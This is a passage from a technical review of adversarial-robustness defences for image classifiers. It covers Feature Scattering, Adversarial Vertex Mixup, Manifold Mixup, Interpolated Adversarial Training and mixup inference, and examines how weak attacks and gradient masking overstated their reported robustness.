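The result is worst on CIFAR-100, where Feature Scattering had appeared twice as robust as multi-step training but turned out to have almost no robustness. This finding doesn't depend on the surrogate, because Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss reduced the same network's accuracy to 3.0% without one.

On SVHN, the margin loss was nearly as effective as guidance. Accuracy under PGD-100 was also only half the 52.0% that Zhang and Wang first reported. Some of that difference may come from training, because Naseer and colleagues had to train their own SVHN network, whereas they used the released one for CIFAR-10. Even 19.0% overstates robustness, since FAB, the AutoAttack component that searches for the smallest successful change, reduced accuracy to 15.8%, or to 7.9% when combined with guidance.

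Guidance also gave other attacks a useful starting point. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack alone reduced Feature Scattering's accuracy to 59.1% with 5,000 queries. When it followed ten guided steps, it reduced accuracy to 41.2% with 1,000 queries.

### What AutoAttack finds

AutoAttack needs no surrogate and no knowledge of the defence, and it gives almost the same robust accuracy for all three methods. Ma and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 along with attacks that share some of its features. In the table, "large steps" means Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss, "separate targets" means PGD with small steps that targets each wrong class in turn, and "both" means Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss.

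| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD | Large steps | Separate targets | Both | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 90.7 | 61.2 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 38.6 | 36.6 |
| Feature Scattering | 90.0 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 36.7 |
| Adversarial Interpolation Training | 90.3 | 73.1 | 52.9 | 66.3 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

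Under PGD, the defences ranked in the reverse of their true order, with multi-step adversarial training last instead of first. The three newer defences have some real robustness, unlike the network that Fu and colleagues trained with smoothing alone. Their clean accuracy is about three points higher than that of multi-step training, but their robust accuracy is about eight points lower.

Large steps alone were enough for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy to break the network of Fu and colleagues. But Naseer and colleagues report that the same attack left Feature Scattering with 64.2% accuracy, so for that defence the loss mattered as well as the step size. Combining separate targets with large steps mattered most against Adversarial Interpolation Training. Separate targets alone lowered its accuracy by 7 points and large steps alone by 20, but together they lowered it by almost 36. A fixed target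 probably helps because smoothing makes all the wrong classes look equally unpromising at the start of the attack.

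## Adversarial Vertex Mixup

Adversarial Vertex Mixup (AVmixup) makes an image's label softer the further the image moves in the direction of an attack, whereas Feature Scattering gives every altered image the same smoothed label regardless of distance. *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) proposed the method as a remedy for overfitting in multi-step adversarial training, and also combined it with Feature Scattering. AVmixup raised accuracy on clean images by 3 to 14 points on four datasets. Its effect on robustness is much less clear, because the robustness gains shrink or vanish when the attacker changes the loss.

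### Adversarial feature overfitting

Adversarially trained networks do far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Lee and colleagues attribute this gap to what they call adversarial feature overfitting. With too few training images, some unreliable patterns look reliable by chance, so the network relies on them and drops others that would have helped it on new images.

They work this out for a linear classifier with two classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and $d+1$ features:

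- One strong feature is normally distributed around $y$, with a small standard deviation $\sigma_A$.
- The other $d$ features are weak. They are distributed around $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small, with a much larger standard deviation $\sigma_B$.
- In the training sample, $c$ of the weak features happen to look exactly like the strong one. These are the lookalikes. The remaining $d-c$ weak features look as weak as they are.

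The classifier adds up the features with non-negative weights that sum to 1 and predicts the sign of the total. Lee and colleagues judge it by the variance of this total, which they want to be small. Their first theorem is the reason. It uses a simpler model in which all features have the same standard deviation, and compares an ordinary classification problem, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, to a problem under attack where the standard deviation is only $\nu\sigma_s$. With $n$ training examples, the two problems have the same upper bound on error, with high probability, if

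$$\varepsilon \le \frac{(2\sqrt{n}-1)(1-\nu)}{2\sqrt{n}+4\sigma_s}$$

For $n = 100$ and $\sigma_s = 1$, the right-hand side is about $0.79(1-\nu)$. If the features vary as much as before ($\nu = 1$), any attack worsens the bound. If they vary half as much ($\nu = 0.5$), an attack with a budget of up to 0.40 doesn't worsen it.

The other two theorems ask which weights make the variance smallest. On the training sample, the answer is to give the $d-c$ ordinary weak features practically no weight. On the true distribution, each of them should get

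$$w = \frac{c}{cd+2c+1}$$

Adversarial training pushes these weights to zero, because an attacker whose budget exceeds $\eta$ can reverse the average sign of a weak feature. Zero is below the value that minimises the variance on new data. Suppose four of ten weak features are lookalikes. The formula gives each of the other six a weight of 0.082, so together they have 49% of the total weight. If their weights fall to zero instead, the variance on new data doubles, from about $0.08\sigma_B^2$ to $0.16\sigma_B^2$.

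### Problems with the theory

The formula assumes that the classifier gives the strong feature and its lookalikes equal weight. This describes training fairly well, since the features can't be told apart there, but on the true distribution the variance is lowest when nearly all the weight goes to the strong feature.

A more serious problem is that low variance is not the same as robustness. In the first theorem only the variance changes, but shifting weight to weak features also lowers a classifier's average score. An attacker lowers every feature by $\varepsilon$ for the positive class, so a weak feature contributes $\eta - \varepsilon$ on average, which is negative if $\eta < \varepsilon$. Giving such a feature any weight then lowers the average score under attack and adds noise, which can only hurt a classifier that was right more than half the time.

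In the example with ten weak features, take $\eta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\sigma_B = 0.5$, with $\sigma_A$ small enough to ignore. The classifier that drops the six weak features has a robust accuracy of 74%. The classifier with the weights from the formula has half the variance but a robust accuracy of 62%. The condition $\eta < \varepsilon$ is also the one under which adversarial training drives the weights to zero, so in this model it removes the features when doing so improves robust accuracy.

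None of the theorems cover soft labels either. Lee and colleagues argue informally that soft labels keep the weights of useful features from reaching zero. Their extension of this account to deep networks is a conjecture, based on the idea that features in such networks are intertwined. Their empirical support is a training curve on CIFAR-10, where the PGD-10 accuracy of a plain adversarially trained network began to fall after about 40,000 of 80,000 training steps, while that of an AVmixup network kept rising. This decline is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues documented, but the curve can't show that lookalike features cause it.

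### How the method works

AVmixup needs only a few extra lines of code and almost no extra computation:

1. Run the usual training attack (ten PGD steps within a budget of 8/255) to find a perturbation $\delta$ for the image $x$.
2. Extend the perturbation by a factor $\gamma \ge 1$. The resulting point, $x_{av} = x + \gamma\delta$, is the adversarial vertex.
3. Draw a number $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and train on the point
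$$\hat{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,x_{av}$$
4. Average two smoothed labels with the same weight. The label for the clean image has true-class mass $\lambda_1$, the label for the vertex has true-class mass $\lambda_2$, and each spreads the rest evenly over the wrong classes. The true-class mass of the training label is
$$\alpha\lambda_1 + (1-\alpha)\lambda_2$$

The main experiments use $\gamma = 2$, $\lambda_1 = 1.0$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. With ten classes, the labels along the line are as follows:

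| $\alpha$ | Perturbation | True-class mass | Each wrong class | Preferred logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean image) | none | 1.0 | 0 | No finite value |
| 0.75 | $0.5\delta$ | 0.775 | 0.025 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | $\delta$ | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | $1.5\delta$ | 0.325 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| 0 (vertex) | $2\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The midpoint between the clean image and the vertex is the ordinary adversarial example, whose label gives the true class a mass of 0.55. The vertex can be up to 16/255 from the clean image and has a uniform label. Half of the training points lie beyond the ordinary adversarial example. The network therefore learns to become steadily less confident as the image moves in the direction of the attack, reaching a uniform prediction at twice the ordinary adversarial example's distance from the clean image.

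The two settings have to fit each other. With $\gamma = 1$ and the same labels, the ordinary adversarial example is itself the vertex and carries the uniform label, so the network is not trained to recognise it. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, this version had 92.9% clean accuracy but only 7.4% under PGD-10. With $\gamma = 2$, PGD-10 accuracy was 53.2%. The main results give 62.7% for the same settings, and Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference.

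### Results on CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 networks with plain adversarial training (one-hot targets), with uniform label smoothing, and with AVmixup. In *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training* (2023), Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues trained the same architecture with AVmixup again and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-20.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
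|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.9 | 62.7 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| Label smoothing, true-class mass 0.8 | 87.3 | 66.1 | 53.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| AVmixup | 93.2 | 78.3 | 62.7 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| AVmixup, trained by Adachi and colleagues | 94.8 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 54.8 |

AVmixup was 11.9 points more accurate than plain adversarial training under PGD-20, but only 6.3 points more accurate under CW-20, which is PGD with the margin loss. The second training run scored almost seven points higher than the first under PGD-20 but only about one point higher under CW-20, so most of this gain disappeared when the attack's loss changed. Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 20 lowered AVmixup's accuracy by 4.4 points and that of plain adversarial training by 1.3.

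The baseline was also weak. Its 47.7% under PGD-10 is close to what Rice and colleagues measured after robust overfitting. In *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021), plain adversarial training on a WideResNet-34 reached 56.5% under PGD-10 and 52.0% under full AutoAttack. AVmixup's 53.6% comes from CW-20 alone, a much weaker test than AutoAttack. AVmixup may therefore be no more robust than a well-trained baseline, although its clean accuracy is about seven points higher.

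When Adachi and colleagues also increased the attacker's budget beyond 8/255, AVmixup's accuracy fell much more steeply than that of plain adversarial training. They concluded that AVmixup overfits to the budget used in training. A simple explanation is that AVmixup trains on images altered by up to 16/255, but with labels that approach uniform, so the correct logit has hardly any lead there for an attacker to overcome. This doesn't count against the results at 8/255, but it matters to anyone who needs protection against larger changes.

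### Why the margin loss does more damage

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the smaller gain under CW-20 and suggest that interpolation is the cause. In their view, a network trained on interpolated points fits the training features very tightly, so AVmixup resists the attack used in training but may not resist others. To support this, they trained four networks without adversarial examples, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

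| Accuracy (%) | Clean test images | Noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.5 | 85.8 |
| Mixup | 95.9 | 89.0 |
| Training on noisy images | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| Mixup of noisy images | 92.6 | 94.9 |

The last network was 2.3 points better on noisy images than on clean ones. Without mixup, the gap was only 0.2 points, so mixup seems to make a network's performance depend more on the kind of image it trained on.

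But noise, unlike adversarial examples, is not tailored to each network. Figures in the same paper's appendix allow a more direct test. Lee and colleagues made adversarial examples on other networks, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss, and tested AVmixup on both sets. If AVmixup had only learned to resist cross-entropy examples, it should have misclassified the margin-loss examples more often.

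The margin loss had little or no advantage over cross-entropy when the examples were made with the plain adversarially trained network. AVmixup's accuracy on these examples was 68.5% for cross-entropy and 69.4% for the margin loss on CIFAR-10, and 44.8% and 43.8% on CIFAR-100. The margin loss had a large advantage only when the attacker used AVmixup's own gradients. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was then 38.5% under PGD-20, which uses cross-entropy, and 23.5% under CW-20, which uses the margin loss. Transferred examples are weak and could hide a small difference, but probably not one of 15 points. The more likely explanation is gradient masking, in which the gradient of AVmixup's cross-entropy loss is a poor guide to the errors it makes on both kinds of example.

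The soft labels probably matter more here than the interpolated images. Adachi and colleagues trained on mixtures of clean and adversarial images, much as AVmixup does with $\gamma = 1$, and varied only the labels. Under PGD-20, training on these mixtures gave 44.7% accuracy with one-hot labels and 61.0% with soft labels, compared with 50.8% for their plain adversarial training.

Their own method, M²AT, goes further by making two copies of each image, one with the perturbation only inside a random rectangle and one with it only outside, and training on a weighted average of the two. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 49.3% with one-hot targets and 80.7% with soft labels. Under CW-20, the complete method's accuracy was 56.9%. This study's CW-20 results need some caution, since its plain adversarially trained network scored only 30.2%, far below the 47% that Lee and colleagues measured. But if CW-20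 fooled the M²AT network on 43% of the images, the PGD-20 score overstated its robustness by at least 23.8 points.

### CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet

For the other three datasets, the main results of Lee and colleagues leave out the margin-loss attack. Their appendix gives it for CIFAR-100 only.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 61.3 | 25.2 | 23.0 |
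| CIFAR-100, smoothing, true-class mass 0.8 | 62.1 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-100, AVmixup | 74.8 | 38.5 | 23.5 |
| SVHN, plain adversarial training | 92.4 | 58.2 | not given |
| SVHN, AVmixup | 95.6 | 61.9 | not given |
| Tiny ImageNet, plain adversarial training | 41.7 | 13.1 | not given |
| Tiny ImageNet, AVmixup | 54.3 | 20.3 | not given |

On CIFAR-100, AVmixup's gain shrinks from 13 points under PGD-20 to half a point under CW-20, and ordinary label smoothing does better. From the main results alone, a reader would conclude that AVmixup had made the network about 50% more robust. The Tiny ImageNet result is similarly doubtful, because Lee and colleagues observe that the weakness under CW-20 gets worse with more classes and fewer images per class. They expected little improvement on SVHN, where adversarial training overfits less.

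Lee and colleagues kept $\lambda_2$ at 0.1 on these datasets, but that value makes the vertex label uniform only when there are ten classes. With 100 classes, the label gives the correct class 0.1 and each other class about 0.009, so it still favours the correct class by a factor of 11.

Adachi and colleagues adapted the released CIFAR-10 code to CIFAR-100 and could not reproduce the original results. Their AVmixup network reached 71.4% accuracy on clean images, 27.1% under PGD-20 and 19.8% under CW-20. Most of the gain in clean accuracy remained, but the gain under PGD-20 shrank to about two points over the published baseline.

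### What the transfer test can detect

Lee and colleagues tested for gradient masking by checking that transferred examples did less damage to AVmixup on CIFAR-10 than a direct attack. AVmixup's accuracy was 89.5% on examples from an ordinary network, 68.5% on examples from a plain adversarially trained network, and 70.5% and 71.5% on examples from two networks with smoothed labels. All four figures exceed its 58.2% accuracy under direct PGD-20, and Lee and colleagues concluded that AVmixup's improvement came from real robustness.

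The test is too lenient to support that conclusion. Transferred examples do much less damage than direct attacks even without masking. The plain adversarially trained network kept at least 64.9% accuracy on them, compared with 46.3% under PGD-20, so masking could have inflated its PGD-20 accuracy by 18 points without the test detecting it.

On CIFAR-100, AVmixup also passed the transfer test, with accuracy of at least 44.8% on transferred PGD-20 examples and 38.5% under direct PGD-20. But CW-20 lowered its accuracy to 23.5%, so the PGD-20 score overstated its robustness by at least 15 percentage points.

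In the same experiment, the plain adversarially trained network correctly classified 72.3% of the adversarial examples made on AVmixup, but only about 65% of those made on the two smoothed networks. AVmixup's gradients may produce weaker adversarial examples, or AVmixup may just resemble the plain network less than the smoothed networks do.

Two of AVmixup's three inventors later studied gradient masking directly. In *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021) concluded that combining Gaussian noise with label smoothing, as Shafahi and colleagues did, does not make a network more robust. They proposed a check for masking that builds on the comparison with black-box attacks, and a measure of robustness based on how sharply the loss surface curves. Under their evaluation, some falsely robust models performed up to 32% worse than under earlier measures.

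### Combination with Feature Scattering

If AVmixup fits the training attack too closely, more varied adversarial examples should help. Lee and colleagues therefore combined it with Feature Scattering, whose batch-wide perturbations provide that variety. Feature Scattering's examples already lie at the edge of the perturbation budget, so they set $\gamma = 1$ on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Adversarial Vertex Mixup combined with Feature Scattering had the highest scores of any version. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 81.9% under PGD-100 and 69.5% under CW-100, compared with 67.4% and 58.3% for Feature Scattering alone. On SVHN, it improved accuracy under CW-100 from 38.9% to 62.0%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose less, from 42.8% to 46.3% under PGD-100 and from 24.9% to 31.2% under CW-100.

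The labels were very different from those of the original method. The clean image had a true-class mass of 0.5 and the vertex 0.7, so the label became firmer, not softer, as the image moved in the direction of the attack. Lee and colleagues tried six settings on CIFAR-10:

| True-class mass, clean image | True-class mass, vertex | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
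| 1.0 | 0.5 | 93.1 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 92.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.3 | 71.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 82.3 | 71.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.9 | 74.4 | 62.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 92.1 | 78.7 | 63.0 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under PGD-20 varied by 29 points. It was lowest for the two settings with a softer label at the vertex and highest for the three with a firmer one. A firmer label at the vertex trains the network to grow more confident along the training perturbation. That may steer gradient attacks away from directions where errors lie, which would raise PGD scores without removing the errors. The published setting is the best of the six. Choosing settings by their accuracy under PGD is risky for a method like this, because gradient masking can raise that accuracy as readily as robustness can.

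Doubling $\gamma$ to 2 at the published label setting gave a network with 95.2% clean accuracy, 95.9% under FGSM and 52.9% under PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, where the published $\gamma$ was 1.5, the combination was also slightly more accurate under FGSM (78.9%) than on clean images (78.6%). Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is normally a sign of label leaking. Lee and colleagues rule that out because Feature Scattering does not use labels to make its perturbations. They attribute the result to training images that lie, on average, further from the clean image. Whatever the cause, accuracy under single-step FGSM is almost useless as a measure of these networks' robustness.

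### Results under the guided attack

Naseer and colleagues ran their guided attack, which uses a direction from a second network, on a defence they call AvMix. They don't specify the version, but it was probably the combination with Feature Scattering. They give its label setting as 0.5–0.7, which matches the combination's two true-class masses rather than the original method's 1.0 and 0.1. They also describe it as a single-step defence, and its 72.1% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 is far above the original method's 58.2%. The only evidence against this is its clean accuracy (93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on CIFAR-100), which is closer to the original method's.

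The first two columns of figures show the results Lee and colleagues reported for the combination. The other three show what Naseer and colleagues measured on networks they trained themselves from released code.

| Accuracy (%) | PGD-100, reported | CW-100, reported | PGD-100, copy | CW-100, copy | Guided, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 59.7 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.3 | 31.2 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 1.9 |
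| SVHN | 70.2 | 62.0 | 40.5 | 37.3 | 36.0 |

The CIFAR-100 result is the most damaging. The copy scored close to the original under PGD-100 and CW-100, so it was a reasonable substitute. The guided attack left the copy with almost no robustness, while plain adversarial training kept 23.0%.

On CIFAR-10, Adversarial Vertex Mixup's 46.4% accuracy under attack is slightly better than the 44.0% of plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is much higher. But its accuracy under attack fell from 57.5% after 10 steps to 51.5% after 20 and 46.4% after 50, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further.

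The SVHN result is weaker evidence about the published network. Ordinary PGD-100 reduced the copy's accuracy to 40.5%, thirty points below the reported figure, and guidance improved on CW-100 by only about one point. Either the copy was much less robust than the original or the two teams' attacks differed in strength.

It is still unclear how robust AVmixup is without Feature Scattering, because nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for it. Naseer and colleagues ran the components of AutoAttack on Feature Scattering but not on AVmixup, and Bunk and colleagues ran AutoAttack on other mixup defences. The strongest direct attack reported on AVmixup is CW-20, under which the published networks reached 53.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23.5% on CIFAR-100. These figures are upper limits on the networks' robust accuracy.

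## Mixing different images: interpolated adversarial training and mixup inference

Ordinary mixup blends two different training images, whereas AVmixup blends an image with its own perturbed copy. Alone, ordinary mixup gives almost no protection against multi-step attacks. Combined with adversarial training, it can raise accuracy on clean images by several points, but it improves robustness only slightly.

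### Manifold Mixup and one-step attacks

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, extended mixup from pixels to the features inside a network:

1. For each batch, pick a layer at random. Picking the input layer gives ordinary mixup.
2. Run two batches of images through the network up to that layer.
3. Average the two sets of features, and the two sets of one-hot labels, with the same random weight $\lambda$.
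4. Run the mixed features through the remaining layers, compute the loss against the mixed labels, and update all the weights, including those before the mixing layer.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, this cut a ResNet-18's test error from 4.8% to 3.0%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary mixup. Accuracy under FGSM improved much more, from 36.3% without mixing to 71.5% with mixup and 77.5% with Manifold Mixup. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 56.1%, so Manifold Mixup seemed to beat adversarial training without using any adversarial examples.

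However, Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement under PGD. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) later reported the accuracy of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. With Manifold Mixup, it was 61.6% under FGSM, 10.2% under PGD-7 and 1.7% under PGD-20. With ordinary mixup, the figures were 67.4%, 7.3% and 0.7%.

Verma and colleagues had expected something like this, because mixing trains the network on points between pairs of images. Those points cover only some of the directions around each image, while an attacker can use any direction.

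### Why smoothness between images protects so little

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, worked out which directions mixup covers. They consider a classifier with two classes and a single score $f(x)$, and approximate the mixup loss around each of the $n$ training images $x_i$. The result is the ordinary loss plus three extra terms, one of which penalises steep gradients:

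$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\;\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)(r-x_i)^{\top}\big]\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

Here $r$ is a random training image and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1. The penalty is large if the score changes quickly along directions in which other training images differ from $x_i$. Photographs differ mostly in broad areas of light and colour, and much less in fine pixel-level patterns. A network can therefore keep steep gradients along those fine patterns with little penalty, and an attacker can exploit those gradients.

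This helps explain the difference between one-step and multi-step attacks. If mixup has flattened the loss close to the image, the single gradient that FGSM uses may be a poor guide to the loss 8/255 away, whereas PGD can follow the slope as it steepens. Even an ordinary network shows some of this effect. In tests by Lamb and colleagues, its accuracy was 43.1% under FGSM and zero under PGD-20.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that looks more encouraging. For a network that classifies all its training images correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximate adversarial loss, so lowering one keeps the other low. The adversarial loss allows each image to change by a Euclidean distance of

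$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;c_x\sqrt{d}\;\big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),\,x_i)\big|$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $c_x\sqrt{d}$ is a length that every image vector reaches or exceeds. The average is over a distribution that favours large $\lambda$. When mixup draws its weights evenly between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ is one third.

This distance depends on the trained network, which limits what the theorem promises. The proof assumes that $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^{\top}x$, as in a network with ReLU activations and no bias terms. Under that assumption, the distance can be no more than

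$$\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;\frac{|f(x_i)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert_2}$$

The fraction is the linear estimate of how far the image lies from the decision boundary. The theorem therefore covers changes of at most a third of that estimated distance, however small it is, and it doesn't imply that mixup moves the boundary further away. Zhang and colleagues claim protection only against small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step.

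Even very small attacks can do more damage to networks trained with mixup. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined mixup as a defence against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training images from a trained network. The networks trained with mixup were 8.7 to 11.8 points less accurate than ordinary ones under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.0005, which is about a sixtieth of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

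### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Lamb and colleagues combined mixup with adversarial training. Each training step of Interpolated Adversarial Training has four parts:

1. Mix pairs of clean images and their labels, and compute the loss on the mixtures.
2. Attack each clean image separately with PGD-7, using its own one-hot label.
3. Mix pairs of the resulting adversarial images, with their labels, and compute the loss again.
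4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

The attack in part 2 uses one-hot labels, so soft labels affect only the training loss. Lamb and colleagues trained their baseline on equal shares of clean and adversarial images too, so mixing is the only difference between the methods. They tried mixup and Manifold Mixup.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, no mixing | 87.7 | 58.1 | 49.0 | 45.1 |
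| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, mixup | 93.6 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, Manifold Mixup | 93.5 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, no mixing | 85.9 | 51.4 | 42.2 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, mixup | 89.9 | 59.3 | 44.6 | 38.4 |
| SVHN, WideResNet, no mixing | 93.9 | 70.9 | 53.0 | 46.5 |
| SVHN, WideResNet, mixup | 96.5 | 77.9 | 54.3 | 41.6 |
| SVHN, WideResNet, Manifold Mixup | 96.6 | 77.7 | 57.4 | 47.2 |

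On CIFAR-10, mixing improved clean accuracy by four to six points and left accuracy under PGD-20 almost unchanged. FGSM again overstated the benefit, with gains of about seven or eight points that disappeared under PGD-20. On SVHN, the mixup version was slightly more accurate than the baseline under PGD-7 but five points less accurate under PGD-20.

The benefit also depends on the perturbation budget. Under 20-step attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the mixup version had 82.1% accuracy at a budget of 1/255, compared with 78.6% for the baseline. At 10/255, it had 21.5%, compared with 25.3%. Mixing improved accuracy on clean and slightly altered images but reduced it somewhat under larger changes.

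Lamb and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better clean accuracy. Mixing provides more varied training images, and it may also stop the network from storing unnecessary detail about each one. To test the second idea, they froze trained networks and trained a small classifier on their features to predict random labels for 10,000 images. The classifier fitted 92% of the labels using features from ordinary training and 97% using features from adversarial training, but only 71% using features from Interpolated Adversarial Training with Manifold Mixup.

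The robustness results warrant more caution. The baseline trained for 200 passes through the data, long enough for robust overfitting, so early stopping might have made it more robust than the mixup version. All the attacks also used cross-entropy. However, there is little sign of severe gradient masking. At a budget of 5/255, increasing the attack from 5 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for the mixup version and 1.5 for the baseline, and almost all of the drop came within the first 100 steps.

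Bunk and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a version of Interpolated Adversarial Training that used only mixed adversarial images, without the clean half. Its accuracy under attack was 46.6%, compared with 47.3% for adversarial training without mixing. Its accuracy on clean images was also lower (82.5% versus 83.3%), so the gain in clean accuracy probably depends on including mixed clean images. Researchers still use Interpolated Adversarial Training as a baseline, and *Generalist++* (2025) groups it with methods for improving clean accuracy.

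### Mixing at test time

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, used mixing to defend a network after training. They argued that a perturbation works only close to the image for which the attacker designed it, so blending that image with unrelated ones should disrupt the attack. The main version of the defence classifies an image $x$ in four steps:

1. Find the class that the network predicts for $x$.
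2. Pick a random clean image $s$ from any other class.
3. Run the network on the mixture $0.6x + 0.4s$.
4. Repeat with different images $s$, 30 times in the original experiments, and average the outputs.

Mixing reduces a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255 and combines it with a different image each time. It also scales down the original image by the same factor. In a fully linear classifier, the evidence for the correct class and the damage from the attack would both shrink by 40%, so the smaller perturbation would bring no benefit. Any gain must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

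The strongest base network was a ResNet-50 that had gone through Interpolated Adversarial Training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 changed with the attacker's knowledge of the defence:

| Defence and attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No mixing at test time, PGD | 42.5 |
| Mixup inference, attacker unaware of it | 63.4 |
| Mixup inference, adaptive attack by Pang and colleagues | about 57 |
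| Mixup inference, attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 43.9 |

Tramèr and colleagues quote the accuracy as 63.4%, while the original table has 63.3%. It was measured against an attacker who runs PGD on the base network alone and then submits the images to the defended network. Almost any random disturbance helps against such an attacker. Adding Gaussian noise to the images instead of mixing them raised accuracy to 53.5%, about half of the improvement from mixing, and random cropping and resizing raised it to about 60%.

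Pang and colleagues used an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, and it lowered accuracy to about 57%. Their appendix describes a sound method, which averages the gradient over several mixtures at each step. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the code instead ran separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations. This can cancel much of the attack. If half the runs raise a pixel value by 8 and half lower it by 8, the average change is zero. Averaging the gradients first gives the attacker a single direction in which to move the full distance.

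Tramèr and colleagues put the whole mixing procedure inside PGD. At each of 50 steps, they drew new images to mix, as many as the defence uses, and computed the gradient through all the mixtures. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the base network. They thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower it further, but did not run them because the mixing adds a lot of computation to each step. The defence therefore provides almost no robustness, and in the original tests it also reduced clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.2%.

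This failure has a different cause from that of the heavily smoothed networks. Those networks' own gradients are misleading, whereas mixup inference adds randomness that the original attack handled badly. The failure therefore provides little evidence about whether training with soft labels makes a network robust.

### When the label no longer matches the mixture

Combining mixup with an attack raises a problem about the labels. Suppose a training image is 0.8 times a cat image $x_i$ plus 0.2 times a dog image $x_j$, with the label 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. An attack on the cat image before mixing might push it directly away from the dog image, by $\delta_i = c\,(x_i - x_j)$. The mixture is then

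$$\lambda(x_i+\delta_i) + (1-\lambda)x_j = \lambda(1+c)\,x_i + \big(1-\lambda(1+c)\big)\,x_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $c = 0.25$, the coefficient of the cat image is 1, so the network receives the original cat image with a label that is still 20% dog.

Bunk and colleagues raised this problem in their work on Adversarially Optimized Mixup, and proposed to calculate the label from the position of the mixture. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the two endpoints and $x'_m$ is the mixture, the corrected label weight is

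$$\lambda_y = \mathrm{clamp}\left(1 + \frac{(u_i - x'_m)\cdot(u_j - u_i)}{\lVert u_j - u_i\rVert_2^2},\;0,\;1\right)$$

This finds the nearest point to the mixture on the line through the endpoints, and sets the label by that point's position along the line. In the example, taking the clean cat and dog images as endpoints gives $\lambda_y = 1$, the right label.

However, the published formula takes the perturbed images as endpoints. The mixture always lies on the line between them, so the formula returns the original mixing weight. If the code follows the published formula, the experiments did not test the correction. On a WideResNet-34, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.64% without the correction and 52.69% with it.

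Even a working correction would probably make little difference. Bunk and colleagues point out that a perturbation in thousands of dimensions is unlikely to line up with the direction between two images. The perturbation budget also limits the error. If the cat and dog images differ by 160 levels at some pixel, a perturbation of at most 8 levels restricts $c$ to 0.05, and the correct label would be 0.84 cat instead of 0.80.

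Mixed labels can be inaccurate even without an attack. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes a theory that mixing adds noise to the labels and that networks fit useful features before the noise. This would explain why accuracy sometimes declines when mixup training runs for very long.

### Attacking the mixture

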